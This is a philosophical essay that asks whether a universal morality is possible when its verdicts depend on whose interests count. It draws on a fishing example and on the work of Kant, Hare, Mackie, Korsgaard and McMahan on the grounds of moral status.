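# Can a universal morality be defined if the result depends on whose interests count?

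## What would make a morality universal?

A universal morality would be one set of moral standards that holds for everybody, whatever their country, religion or upbringing. In *Universalism in ethics*, Onora O'Neill (1998) says belief in such standards is common in many ethical traditions and in modern politics, where people rely on it whenever they appeal to universal human rights. Critics usually point to differences between cultures. Another difficulty is that two people who share a culture, and even a rule, can still disagree about which beings the rule protects.

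Suppose Ruth and Karl are at a lake, and Karl wants to fish for fun. Both accept the rule "do not cause needless harm". They have brought lunch, so nobody needs the fish, and both believe that a hook hurts a trout. Both would be appalled to see someone hook a dog by the lip for fun. Ruth concludes that the fishing is wrong. Karl concludes that it is fine, because he thinks the rule does not cover harm to fish. They agree on the rule, the facts and what "needless" means, and differ only over whether fish count.

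### Who acts and who counts

Ruth and Karl are moral agents, which means they can act on moral reasons and other people can hold them responsible for what they do. A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it is an agent. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. The trout is not an agent, and the quarrel at the lake is about whether it is a patient. A being that matters in this way has moral status, which some philosophers call "moral standing" or "moral considerability".

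Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that animals have no moral status but that people should still avoid cruelty to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, his reason was that cruelty to animals can create habits that lead people to mistreat one another. On that view, the dog at the lake gets some protection, but only for the sake of humans and not for its own sake.

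A being's interests are the things that make its existence go better or worse for it. If a hook hurts a trout, the trout has an interest in avoiding it. Philosophers disagree about whether a being must be able to feel in order to have interests. For example, an oak does worse in a drought, but they dispute whether this is bad for the oak in a morally important way. They also disagree about what follows once a being has moral status. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, include the being's interests in that total. Many others hold that moral status creates reasons to act for the being's sake that come before any such calculation, and that an agent who ignores those reasons wrongs the being itself.

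A moral circle is the set of beings that a person, society or theory treats as moral patients. The essay *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* traces the idea to Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle* (1981) and criticizes how loosely people now use it. In one of the essay's examples, John thinks that animals' interests do not matter but is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to humans. Mary thinks that animals' interests do matter but eats animal products anyway. If a moral circle is defined by conduct, John's includes animals and Mary's does not. Defining it by belief reverses the result. Belief is the better guide to what a moral standard requires, because John's reason for sparing animals, which is also Kant's, gives them no moral status.

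A standard also needs an order of priority, which sets the weight or rank of one being's interests against another's when both count. Karl could accept that trout count and still go fishing because he thinks a trout's pain matters very little compared with a person's pleasure. Some philosophers build priority into status by reserving "full moral status" for certain beings, usually humans. They hold that nobody may kill such a being even to save several others, while a rabbit has a weaker claim against being killed, or none. But unequal treatment does not always reflect unequal status. Singer and the philosopher Jeff McMahan both argue that death is a much smaller loss to most animals than to an ordinary adult human. That difference could be reason enough to rescue the human first, even if human and rabbit had the same status.

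In real cases, disagreement about who counts is hard to separate from disagreement about facts. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) reports that fish brains share a basic plan with those of other vertebrates, and says it is reasonable to argue that these shared structures support sentience, the capacity to feel, in fish. Sceptics point to the differences between fish and human brains and to faults in the experiments on fish pain. *Animal Minds, Social Change, and the Future of Fisheries Science* (Ryba and Connell, 2021) suggests that the moral circle helps to explain why the two camps read the same evidence differently. On this hypothesis, people who already count fish expect the sceptics to prove that fish feel nothing, and people who do not count them expect proof that they do. The paper allows that the influence may run the other way, from the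 evidence to the circle.

Agreement on the facts would probably not end the argument. In a 2024 survey in nine EU countries, 71% of respondents agreed that fish can feel pain, according to Faunalytics' *Understanding Perspectives On Aquatic Animal Welfare In Europe*. Compassion in World Farming's *Summary of Recent US Polling Results on Aquatic Animal Welfare* reports 64% among about 1,000 US adults, though a poll by a campaigning group calls for some caution. Fishing remains legal and ordinary in all these countries, so many people presumably believe, as Karl does, that the hook hurts and that catching the fish is still acceptable.

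### Four meanings of "universal"

Things are universal only with respect to some group. Universal suffrage, for instance, gives the vote to all adult citizens of one country. O'Neill separates claims that ethical principles are universal in form from claims about their scope and claims about their content. Distinguishing four meanings of "universal" helps with the question of who counts.

A standard may be universal because it binds every moral agent. Nobody can opt out of morality the way a chess player can escape the rules of chess by quitting the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* (2002) gives an example of a prohibition that no one seriously disputes, the one against killing a person to pay for a holiday. If that prohibition is universal in this sense, it applies to moral agents in every culture, and to any intelligent alien who can understand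 it, whether or not they care about it.

A standard can also be called universal if it gives the same verdict in all relevantly similar cases, a requirement philosophers call universalizability. Such a standard can still rank people very unequally. The English radical William Godwin gave a notorious example in 1793, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* retells. A fire threatens Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, and a rescuer can save only one of them. Godwin would save Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of lives, even if the chambermaid were Godwin's own mother. Many readers find this repellent, but the verdict rests on a general property. The chambermaid would have had the same claim to rescue if she had been about to write the book.

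Whether everyone accepts a morality is a separate question, about what people believe. The nearest example of universal acceptance is a concern to limit harm to other people. According to *The Definition of Morality*, every society's morality includes this concern, and there may be no other content that all moralities share. But societies have differed about which people it covers, so they agree only on limiting harm to *some* human beings. This common rule is close to the one that Ruth and Karl share, which also leaves open which beings are protected.

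Finally, a standard may be universal because it counts every being that has interests. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that utilitarians who aim at the happiness of all should include every being capable of pleasure and pain. He thought this best fitted the universality of the utilitarian principle, and that leaving out the pleasure of any sentient being would be arbitrary. By the same reasoning, he held that the happiness of people not yet born is worth as much as that of people alive now. But if oaks have interests, a theory that counts only pleasure and pain omits them and so is not universal in this sense.

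### How the meanings come apart

Kant's ethics is universal in that it binds every rational being, but it gives no moral status to trout, dogs or any other animal that lacks reason. These positions are consistent, because who must obey a rule and whom the rule protects are separate questions. Most philosophers who believe in a morality for all agents think it also protects some beings who are not agents, such as babies, but they disagree about how far the protection extends.

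In 2026, Oregon's Initiative Petition 28 proposed wide protection for animals but drew too little support to reach the November ballot. Oregon law forbids cruelty to animals but exempts lawful hunting, fishing, slaughter, pest control and research (Maldonado, 2026, *Oregon petition to ban hunting and fishing moves closer to November ballot*). That is roughly Karl's position, since his rule against cruelty leaves out the trout. The petition would have removed the exemptions and exposed people who harm, kill or breed vertebrate animals to prosecution, with exceptions for self-defence and veterinary care. It needed 117,173 valid signatures (VanderHart, 2026, *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn’t make November ballot*) but had 104,262, out of 142,347 accepted for checking (Oregon Elections Division, 2026, *Initiative Petition*).

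Even the campaigners had expected to lose a vote. In *Even the backers of measure to ban hunting, livestock in Oregon think it will fail* (Figueroa, 2026), David Michelson, one of the chief petitioners, conceded that theirs was a minority position. He compared the campaign to the movement for women's suffrage in Oregon, which went to the ballot six times before it won in 1912. The petition's failure is weak evidence of how many Oregonians give fish some weight. Opponents in both parties talked about jobs, food and farming, and a person can believe that a salmon matters but that a fisherman's living matters more. The petition also left out insects, which might have interests, because Oregon law does not class them as animals.

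Applying a morality consistently also doesn't settle whose interests it includes. The entry on impartiality quotes a definition by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which an agent A is impartial in respect R toward a group G if it makes no difference to what A does in that respect which members of G gain or lose by it. The definition doesn't specify the group, so Karl can be perfectly impartial toward humans and dogs while Ruth is perfectly impartial toward all animals that feel. Telling either of them to be more impartial would not help, because the instruction has no definite meaning until someone names the group.

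A standard may also bind people who reject it. If there is a morality that all rational people would endorse under the right conditions, no society may ever have taught it. And even if everyone agreed that fish do not count, Ruth could still ask whether everyone was mistaken.

### The argument from who counts

The difficulty at the lake can be turned into a general argument against universal morality:

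1. A moral standard gives verdicts only after someone or something has settled who counts and with what priority.
2. Different answers to that question give different verdicts.
3. Nothing independent of the chooser settles the answer.
4. Therefore no moral standard is universal.

The chooser is whoever decides whose interests count, whether a person, a legislature, a culture or a philosopher. A basis for that decision independent of the chooser would be a fact about the beings themselves, or a requirement of reason, that would make one answer correct no matter who was choosing.

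Step 1 is too strong if it means that we must decide whether every being's interests count before we can judge any act. We can condemn a murder for money without deciding whether trout count. To judge an act, we only need to decide this for the beings it affects. The narrower claim still applies to many ordinary acts, since a meal, a road or a new house usually affects some being whose status people dispute.

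Some invented numbers make step 2 more exact. Suppose an afternoon's fishing gives Karl 2 units of pleasure and causes the trout 10 units of pain, and let *w* be the weight of a trout's pain relative to a human's pleasure. On a simple utilitarian calculation, the fishing has a net value of 2 − 10*w*. Leaving trout out of the circle means setting *w* at 0, which makes the fishing good. Any weight above 0.2 makes it bad. So the choice of who counts can reverse the verdict, but people who choose different weights can still reach the same verdict. Someone who weighs trout at 0.3 and someone who weighs them equally with humans would both tell Karl not to fish.

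Steps 1 and 2 alone do not rule out a universal morality. Whether a bridge will hold depends on the load, but it is not a matter of opinion, because the load has a true value that engineers can find out. Likewise, morality would not be a matter of opinion if the question of who counts had a correct answer. The case against a universal morality therefore depends on step 3. Sidgwick would reject that step because he thought it unreasonable for anyone to leave out a being that can feel. So would any moral realist who holds that some claims about who counts are true independently of what anyone thinks.

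Gert came close to accepting step 3 but rejected the conclusion. He believed in a morality that all rational people would put forward as a guide for every agent. He also believed that rational, fully informed people can disagree about whom it protects, with no uniquely right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the definition of morality gives the human fetus as an example. A country can set a rule on abortion through law and politics, but on Gert's view that does not make the rule the one correct moral answer. He leaves much of morality settled, including the ban on killing for holiday money, but not every question about whom it protects.

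How much step 4 threatens a universal morality depends on which meaning of "universal" it uses. It most threatens the idea that one standard binds every agent, and with it the view that there is a single true or most justified morality, which David Wong calls universalism in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*. If there is no way to decide between Ruth's circle and Karl's, it seems that the standard binding Ruth forbids the fishing while the standard binding Karl permits it, which is a form of moral relativism. Gert's alternative is that one standard binds them both but gives no single verdict about trout.

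The argument doesn't rule out universalizability, because Ruth and Karl can each treat like cases alike. But universalizability cannot settle their dispute about whether a trout is like a dog in the way that matters. Universal acceptance also remains possible, since everyone might one day adopt the same circle even if nothing required them to. Anyone who has decided what an interest is can still write down a standard that counts every being with interests, but if step 3 is true, a person who draws a smaller circle has made no mistake.

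## Does requiring the same rule for everyone settle who counts?

Ruth might ask Karl, "What if everyone did that?" She would be asking him to hold himself to a rule he would accept for everyone. If that question could show that Karl must count the trout, reasoning would settle who counts, and step 3 of the argument against universal morality would be false. Kant and the twentieth-century English philosopher R. M. Hare both built moral theories on questions of this kind.

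### Kant's universal law test

Kant's test applies to maxims, which are plans of the form "I will do act A to achieve end E". A person may act on a maxim only if she can will it as a universal law. In *Fellow Creatures* (2004), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard takes this to mean that the person could will everyone to pursue the same end by the same means, with the means still working. In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone short of money did this, lenders wouldn't believe such promises, and a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan. The man cannot will that everyone act on his plan and still expect it to work, so the plan is wrong.

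Karl's maxim is "I will hook trout to enjoy an afternoon". If everyone who wanted a pleasant afternoon did the same, hooks would still catch trout. Hooking a fish depends only on the laws of nature, unlike a false promise, which depends on a convention that widespread abuse would destroy. Korsgaard points out that most of what people do to animals, including eating, hunting and experimenting on them, also depends only on the laws of nature. Universal fishing might empty the lake, and the maxim could then fail, but she notes that this would show only a duty to other people who want to fish.

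Korsgaard does not conclude that fishing is fine. The test also fails to rule out similar acts against humans, since stabbing someone works however many people do it. It even has trouble with deception when the victim is an animal. Korsgaard imagines a vivisectionist who lures a former pet to the laboratory table by promising it a treat. If everyone made false promises, lenders would learn to distrust them, but cats would probably still come for the treat. She sees this as a flaw in the test, because the same reasoning would permit tricks on gullible people.

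Kantians usually turn here to another of Kant's principles, the Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating humanity merely as a means. It handles the stabbing case much better. But Kant used "humanity" to mean rational nature, so the formula protects people only because he had already specified which beings it covers.

### What a universal rule leaves open

A rule against hurting others has this general form:

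*For every agent* a *and every* x *in* D*,* a *must not needlessly hurt* x.

The domain *D* is the set of beings that the rule protects. If *D* contains all humans and no other beings, the rule is "never needlessly hurt a human". If it contains everything that can feel, the rule is "never needlessly hurt a sentient being". Both rules bind every agent, and neither makes an exception for anyone by name. The words "for every" mean the same thing in both, so they don't determine which *D* to use.

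Ruth might prefer to drop *D* and say "never needlessly hurt anything". That rule is simpler, but by Hare's definition it is no more universal than Karl's. In passages Gale quotes in *Hare's Error*, Hare calls a principle universal if it begins with something like "for every" and names no particular individual. He considers "never kill people" more general than a version with exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution, but equally universal. In the same way, "never hurt anything" is more general than "never hurt a human".

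Hare's universalizability rules out some claims, such as Karl saying that he may fish but nobody else in the same position may. According to Lemasters in *Hare on Universalizability*, the philosopher Don Locke complained that this requirement amounts to very little, because it reduces to the trivial claim that cases are alike unless they are different.

### Bennett's trick and the caste rule

Bennett's *Moral Argument* (1960) describes a "logical trick" that makes any judgment universal. Suppose someone condemns a particular act and we ask for the principle behind the judgment. He can describe the act in every detail and declare that any act fitting the description is wrong. The principle mentions nobody by name, but it will never apply to another case. Bennett blocks the trick by requiring that the principle mention only some of the act's features. He admits that this requirement is weak,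 since a person can still include so much detail that no two real situations fit.

A caste morality can satisfy universalizability without the trick. A village might have the rule "anyone born into a low caste must not draw water from an upper-caste well". The rule is short, names no individual and covers every similar case. An upper-caste villager fully satisfies universalizability if he sincerely accepts that the rule would have bound him too, had he been born low. The requirement rules out only a villager who wants to use the well himself whatever caste he was born into.

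Bennett still thought that people could argue rationally about such rules. One person states a principle, and the other looks for a case where the first person would reject the principle's verdict. The first person must then either accept the unwelcome verdict or add a condition to the principle. He can go on adding conditions forever, so nobody can force him to concede, but he may reach a condition that embarrasses him. Bennett's example is a principle that condemns an act only if the agent has a black face. Someone who finds that his judgment needs that condition may realize that he doesn't believe skin colour matters, and withdraw the judgment.

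The villager could go through the same exercise. If he says that low-caste people would dirty the water, a critic can describe a low-caste person who washes more carefully than he does. The villager must let that person use the well or admit that birth alone is his reason. Some villagers would then give up the rule, but others would be comfortable saying that birth is what matters, and a critic using Bennett's method would have no further argument against them.

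Karl is in a similar position. He says that hooking a dog is wrong because it causes needless pain, and Ruth replies that hooking a trout does too. He can add to his rule that the victim must be a mammal. If he finds on reflection that being a mammal seems no more relevant than skin colour, he has learned something and should stop fishing. If it does seem relevant to him, he can consistently keep fishing. This kind of argument can change people's minds about who counts, and probably has, but it depends on what each person already thinks is relevant.

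### Mackie's three stages

People who ask for "the same rule for everyone" often want us to put ourselves in the other person's place as well as be consistent. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie separated these demands into three stages. Meilaender (1980) illustrates them in *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me?* with the example of a strong man who favours ruthless competition.

At the first stage, we ignore merely numerical differences, such as my being this person and your being that one. A strong man easily passes this test if he accepts survival of the fittest for everybody. At the second stage, he imagines himself in a weak man's place and asks whether he would want that life. But he keeps his own values, so he may decide that he would still rather be self-reliant. At the third stage, he also takes on the weak man's preferences, values and ideals, so his own taste for self-reliance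 no longer affects his answer.

At the first stage, other beings come in only as things that a rule does or doesn't mention. Their situation first matters at the second stage, and their own wants only at the third. If Karl stops at the second stage and imagines being a trout with his human tastes, he will hate the hook, but also the cold water and the diet of insects. To learn what is bad for the trout, he has to take on the trout's own likes and dislikes, if it has any.

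Neither the second stage nor the third specifies whose place we should imagine being in. The strong man imagines being the weak man because he, or the person arguing with him, already thinks the weak man's life matters. Karl could carefully do the same for every human and every dog, and stop there. Nobody can do it for a river, which has no preferences to take on. A defender of rivers would call that a limit of the exercise, from which we learn nothing about rivers.

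Meilaender argues that only the first stage can plausibly belong to the logic of moral language, and he reports that Mackie had doubts even about that. He regards the third stage as a moral position in its own right. If that is correct, a person can refuse to take on the trout's preferences without misusing the word "ought".

Meilaender also denies that universalizability covers all of morality. He thinks a person can decide that she ought to give up meat twice a week, because others are hungry, without thinking that everyone like her ought to do the same. According to Lemasters, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a similar example of a pacifist who refuses to fight but will not condemn responsible people who do. These cases seem right to me as descriptions of personal vocations, but they do not help Karl much. Ruth's claim that he is wronging the fish does not describe a vocation, and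 Meilaender accepts that basic duties not to harm others bind everybody.

### Hare's route to everyone's preferences

Hare tried to get from the logic of "ought" to something like Mackie's third stage. He combined universalizability with a second property, prescriptivity. A judgment is prescriptive if nobody can sincerely accept it and then, when the occasion comes, fail to act on it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

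1. If I say that I ought to do something to you, I am prescribing that it happen.
2. Because the judgment is universal, I must also prescribe that it happen to me if I were in exactly your position, with your wants.
3. If I fully understand how strongly you want something, I will want it equally strongly for the case in which I am in your position.
4. I therefore have to weigh your preferences as if they were mine, and the strongest overall preference wins.
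5. The same holds for everyone my act affects, so I ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of all those affected.

Lemasters explains the first two steps with a case from Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963). A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B wants to say that he ought to imprison A. But then he must accept that C ought to imprison him. He can't sincerely prescribe that, so he has to give up the judgment about A. The argument works even if C is unlikely to act or is only imaginary.

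A more ordinary case from *Moral Thinking* (1981), which Gale quotes, shows the later steps. Hare wants to park his car but has to move someone's bicycle to do so, and the owner would rather he didn't. Hare forms a desire, as strong as the owner's, that the bicycle not be moved if he were the owner. His own desire to park is stronger, so he concludes that he should move it. He would reach the same verdict if the bicycle were his and the car belonged to the other man. The result is a form of utilitarianism that weighs preferences instead of pleasure and pain.

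If this works for trout, Karl would have to stop fishing. In the invented numbers used earlier, he wants his afternoon with a strength of 2, and the trout wants to be off the hook with a strength of 10. If Karl fully understood the trout, he would acquire a desire of strength 10 not to be hooked if he were in its place, which would outweigh his desire to fish.

Gale objects that equal weight does not follow from universalizability. Let *w*(*x*) be the weight a rule gives to the preferences of a being *x*. Universalizability requires only that *w*(*x*) = *w*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* are alike in all their universal properties and circumstances. A rule can meet this requirement by giving everyone a weight of 1, by giving every human 1 and every fish 0.1, or by giving humans 1 and everything else 0. Gale's own example of an unequal rule is maximin, the principle associated with John Rawls,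 which gives priority to the worst off.

Hare gave a much uglier example, a fanatical Nazi who wants all Jews killed and sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare conceded that this prescription is universal, though he thought such people are extremely rare. Fishing raises a similar problem for his theory. A Nazi could in principle discover that he had Jewish ancestors, but Karl knows he will never turn out to be a trout, so he can easily say, "If I were a trout, you could hook me." Plenty of other anglers would probably agree to the same rule.

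Hare can answer that they don't mean it, because by step 3, anyone who really grasped what the hook is like for the trout would want it out. But step 3 is a claim about how full understanding affects a person's desires, which goes well beyond requiring the same verdict in like cases. It also applies to the trout only if Karl has some reason to try to understand the trout.

### Who is "affected"?

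Hare concludes that we should count the preferences of "all those affected". Moving the bicycle affects its owner, but also the bicycle, the grass underneath and perhaps a beetle in the grass. Hare counts the owner because the owner has preferences, and he can ignore the bicycle because it has none. This restriction is sensible, but it comes from his account of what morality is about. Someone who thinks that every living thing matters will say that the grass is affected too, and that Hare has left it out by definition.

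It is also unclear whether a trout counts. Hare says that to have a preference is to accept a prescription. If accepting a prescription means being able to assent to it, as in his definition of prescriptivity, then neither a fish nor a newborn baby can do it. But he also counts ordinary desires and likings as prescriptions, and a trout fighting a hook seems to have at least a strong dislike. The broad reading is more attractive, mainly because the narrow one excludes babies, but that is a moral reason for preferring it, and Hare was trying to do without moral reasons.

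The same gap appears in Hare's exchange with Mackie. In *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), Mackie argued that adding up preferences fails to respect the separateness of persons, and he proposed a set of basic rights to protect each individual. In his reply, also titled *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), Hare was puzzled that people who believe in equal concern should object to "giving equal weight to the equal interests of everybody". They disagreed about what equal concern requires. But "everybody" refers to the members of *D*, and neither rights nor equal weight can protect a being outside *D*.

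Peter Singer (1990) defends Hare in *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, but concedes Mackie's point that the meanings of words alone cannot compel anyone to become a utilitarian. He argues that Hare can still reach utilitarianism by adding some of Mackie's own arguments to the analysis of language.

Mackie's best-known argument suggests how this might work. He held that there are no objective moral values, a view known as error theory. If this is true, the Nazi can no longer claim that his ideal has an authority that other people's wishes lack. It is only something he wants, and he has to weigh it against what his victims want. Similarly, an angler can no longer rely on the claim that humans are simply more important than fish, because nothing is important in itself.

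This is a better argument than the one from language alone, and it seriously challenges Karl's position. But denying objective values rules out both Karl's claim that he objectively ranks above the trout and any claim that he is objectively required to count the trout's preferences. A defender of Hare still needs a further premise to show that every preference deserves equal weight, perhaps that we must be able to justify a moral judgment to anyone it affects. That premise raises the question of who is affected again.

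### Korsgaard's argument from valuing ourselves

Korsgaard argues, more ambitiously, that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to animals having moral status, because of the way we have to value ourselves. She first set out this argument at length in the 2004 lecture and developed it in a 2018 book, also called *Fellow Creatures*.

Suppose Karl stops fishing to eat his sandwich. Korsgaard, following Kant, doesn't think the sandwich is valuable in itself. Karl wants it because he is hungry. But he can reflect on his hunger and ask whether it is a good reason to eat, and if he then eats, he treats it as one. He would also expect Ruth not to throw the sandwich in the lake. So he treats something that is good *for him* as good absolutely, as something other people also have reason to respect. In doing this he treats himself as an end in itself, a being whose good matters for its own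 sake.

For Kant, what Karl values in himself is his rational nature, his ability to choose ends and make moral laws. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, distinguishes two sides of this idea. On the active side, we see ourselves as able to make laws for ourselves and others through our choices. On the passive side, we see ourselves as creatures whose good is worth pursuing simply because things can be good or bad for us. Karl's sandwich matters because he gets hungry. If a trout also has a good that it experiences and pursues, Karl must treat that good as mattering in the same way.

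Kant argued that animals cannot place us under obligations because they can't take part in making moral laws. Korsgaard replies that a law can protect those who had no part in making it. If only men can vote and they pass a law guaranteeing free speech to everyone, a woman can invoke it against a man who tries to silence her. Müller (2022) objects in *Korsgaard's Duties Towards Animals* that the resulting duties are "towards" animals in name only, because Korsgaard keeps Kant's idea that a direct duty to another requires each party to be able to constrain the other. Even if he is right, we would still have to treat animals the way Korsgaard says we should.

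A more damaging objection is that we may not *have to* value our animal nature. Birch (2019) grants in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* that we can value ourselves as sentient beings and that most of us do. But Korsgaard's conclusion binds every rational agent only if nobody can act rationally without doing so. In the book she replies that food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain are good for us as animals, and that it would be arbitrary to value only our rational side. Birch answers that an orthodox Kantian can explain most of that list another way, since food and freedom from pain keep a rational being able to reason. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain, but a rational agent might see no good in it, and Birch gives Kant as an example. A creature that valued its body only as support for its mind would be very strange, but it could still act for reasons.

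Korsgaard replies to this in a note to the 2004 lecture, using an argument from Hare that she credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with suggesting. If you were about to lose your rational nature for good, and could decide now whether someone would torture you afterwards, could you honestly say that the torture wouldn't matter? The pain couldn't matter as a threat to your reasoning, because you would have none left.

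I find it very hard to imagine anyone being indifferent to the prospect of this torture, and that counts strongly against the idea that we value our bodies only for the sake of our minds. It doesn't quite answer Birch, whose argument requires only that such indifference be possible. A person might also say that he cares about the torture because it will be happening to *him*. Korsgaard's answer is that "because it is mine" is not a reason anyone else can share, so if it were the whole explanation, we would have no duties to other people either.

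The American philosopher Jeff Sebo (2019) takes a position in between. He doubts that valuing anything commits us to valuing ourselves and others as ends, but he thinks that anyone who accepts this argument for humans should accept it for animals too. This is a problem for a Kantian who fishes. But Karl may believe in human rights for some other reason, or for no reason he could state, in which case the argument doesn't apply to him.

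Someone who accepts all of it still has to decide what "having a good" means. Korsgaard distinguishes several senses. Bad petrol is bad for a car, but only because we want the car to run. Drought is bad for a plant in a deeper sense, since a plant works to maintain itself. An animal also experiences what is good or bad for it, and her main argument extends only to beings that do. In another note she admits that she is tempted to include plants and even, faintly, machines, and that she would not think the argument absurd if it led there. If we used the plant's sense of "good" instead of the animal's, the same reasoning would put the oak in *D* alongside Karl and the trout.

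## What grounds are given for counting humans, animals, plants or rivers?

Korsgaard's argument leaves open which meaning of "good" to use, so many philosophers look for the answer in the properties of the beings themselves. They call a property that gives a being moral status a *ground* of that status. If someone showed that one ground was correct, Ruth and Karl would only have to find out whether a trout has it, and step 3 of the argument against universal morality would be false.

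Most people firmly believe that babies and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status, like other humans, and that most animals have less or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the commonsense view. Some philosophers think full moral status includes a strong reason to help the being and treat it fairly, as well as strong protection against being killed. A farmer sharing out feed among cows, by contrast, does not have to consider fairness.

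The commonsense view is hard to justify. The table shows which beings would have moral status if each ground were the only one.

| Ground | Babies | Humans with the most severe cognitive impairments | Trout | Oaks | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational capacities | No | No | No | No | No |
| Potential for rational capacities | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Membership of the human species | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
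| Special relationships with people | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Yes, if they feel | Probably not | No |
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Belonging to an ecological community | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Rational capacities

In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan describes asking his students why killing one of them would be worse than killing a squirrel. They always mention mental abilities, such as self-consciousness, language, planning and knowing right from wrong. He can't recall anyone answering "because we are human". For Kant, the ability that matters is autonomy, the capacity to choose ends by reasoning. Other philosophers have proposed awareness of oneself as continuing through time, or the capacity to care about things.

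One argument for autonomy as a ground comes from Warren Quinn, who saw morality as giving each person authority over a sphere of their own. A surgeon may operate on Ruth only if she agrees. A trout can neither give nor withhold permission, so it has no such authority. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy could give moral standing even to a being with no welfare, a possibility he thinks philosophers should examine because of future AI systems.

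This ground does not favour humans as such, since intelligent Martians would qualify and newborn babies would not. Killing a baby would devastate its parents, which is a reason not to do it, but for their sake rather than the baby's. Kant likewise thought we should treat dogs well for the sake of people.

An obvious way to repair the reason criterion is to count the capacity to *develop* reason. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the armed forces. The comparison is a little unfair, because potential sometimes matters before it is realized. Schools give extra lessons to children who might become fine musicians, and adults would wrong a child by failing to prepare her for adult life. But early fetuses also have the potential to develop reason, so anyone who accepts the repair has to give them the same status. The repair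 also still leaves out people whose impairments are severe and permanent.

McMahan argues that some people with severe cognitive impairments have mental capacities no greater than a chimpanzee's. A human brain develops gradually, from having no mental capacities to having more than any ape, so at some stage its capacities are broadly comparable to a chimpanzee's. A genetic defect or an injury could stop development at or before that point. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that anyone can make such comparisons with certainty and points out that some people with severe impairments plainly appreciate music. McMahan replies that anyone who relies on an ability like this must explain why it is relevant to moral status.

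The difficulty affects every mental capacity. On the commonsense view, a baby has full moral status and a dog does not, so the level of the capacity required for that status must be one that a baby reaches and a dog doesn't. If a dog has at least as much of the capacity as a baby, no such level exists. Counting potential allows the baby to qualify, but the same problem then arises for a person with a permanent impairment.

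In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan observes that most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult, but hardly anyone would accept killing a human with comparable capacities for the same purpose. To be consistent, a person can raise the status of the chimpanzee, deny that an individual's own capacities decide the matter, or lower the status of some humans, which almost everyone refuses to do. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and McMahan thinks that nobody has answered it satisfactorily.

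### Membership of the human species

If being human is enough for full moral status, every human has it, however impaired. But suppose a child of an intelligent Martian species has the same severe impairment as a human child. Protecting only the human child would seem arbitrary, so defenders of this ground usually widen it to membership of any species whose normal members can reason. Carl Cohen used this idea in 1986 to defend experiments on animals, arguing that a human who cannot reason still belongs to a rational kind, unlike a rat.

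McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, replies that a property does not become part of an individual's nature just because it is typical of the group. He imagines that original sin is real, so that all humans are born sinful and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them. God creates one woman without this sin, in a society where nobody has heard of Jesus. By Cohen's reasoning, she deserves hell as much as the others because she belongs to a sinful kind. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by what she herself is like.

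Another of McMahan's examples concerns Superchimps, chimpanzees whose minds have been artificially enhanced so that they can reason as well as humans. While they are a small minority, the normal chimpanzee still can't reason, so ordinary chimpanzees keep their low status. If Superchimps become the majority, the norm for the species changes, and every ordinary chimpanzee gains a higher moral status without changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a sequel in which the Superchimps become a separate species, and one is born with an impairment that leaves it with exactly the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. It has full status and the ordinary chimpanzee does not, though the two differ only in species.

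A defender could answer that the impaired Superchimp has suffered a misfortune and the ordinary chimpanzee has not, because only the Superchimp lacks something its kind normally has. Many people feel the same way about impaired humans, which probably explains much of the appeal of species membership. But a misfortune is mainly a reason to help someone, and it is less clear why it would make killing them worse.

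Some religious believers hold that all humans have souls and that no other animals do. If that were true, and if having a soul gave a being moral status, the commonsense view would be correct, and its ground would not depend on who was choosing. McMahan asks when in evolution souls first appeared, and what happens to the soul of an embryo that splits into twins. He thinks nobody can answer such questions satisfactorily. A believer may accept having no answers, but Ruth and Karl could not use the soul to settle their argument unless they both already believed in it.

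### Special relationships

A father has a stronger reason to protect his own child than a stranger's. T. M. Scanlon suggests that being "of human born" similarly gives other humans a strong reason to treat someone as one of them, whatever that person's capacities. Bernard Williams defended loyalty to fellow humans, and Kittay relies on the fact that every human is somebody's child. These accounts include babies and people with severe impairments but exclude trout. Versions based on a shared social life may also include family dogs.

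McMahan objects that a relationship gives reasons only to those who are in it. Martians who landed on Earth would have no family tie to a human baby, and so no reason of this kind to spare it. At most they would have to spare it out of respect for other humans, as we might spare a neighbour's cat. But moral status is supposed to give every moral agent a reason. This is a serious problem for a universal morality, because if relationships are the ground for counting someone, humans and Martians would each have to count their own kind.

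McMahan also doubts that biology creates a morally important tie. Belonging to the same species seems to him more like belonging to the same race than like being someone's parent. A defender could reply that human solidarity is useful because it protects the weakest humans. McMahan thinks it also encourages people to ignore the interests of animals, and that the animals who suffer as a result far outnumber the impaired humans who benefit.

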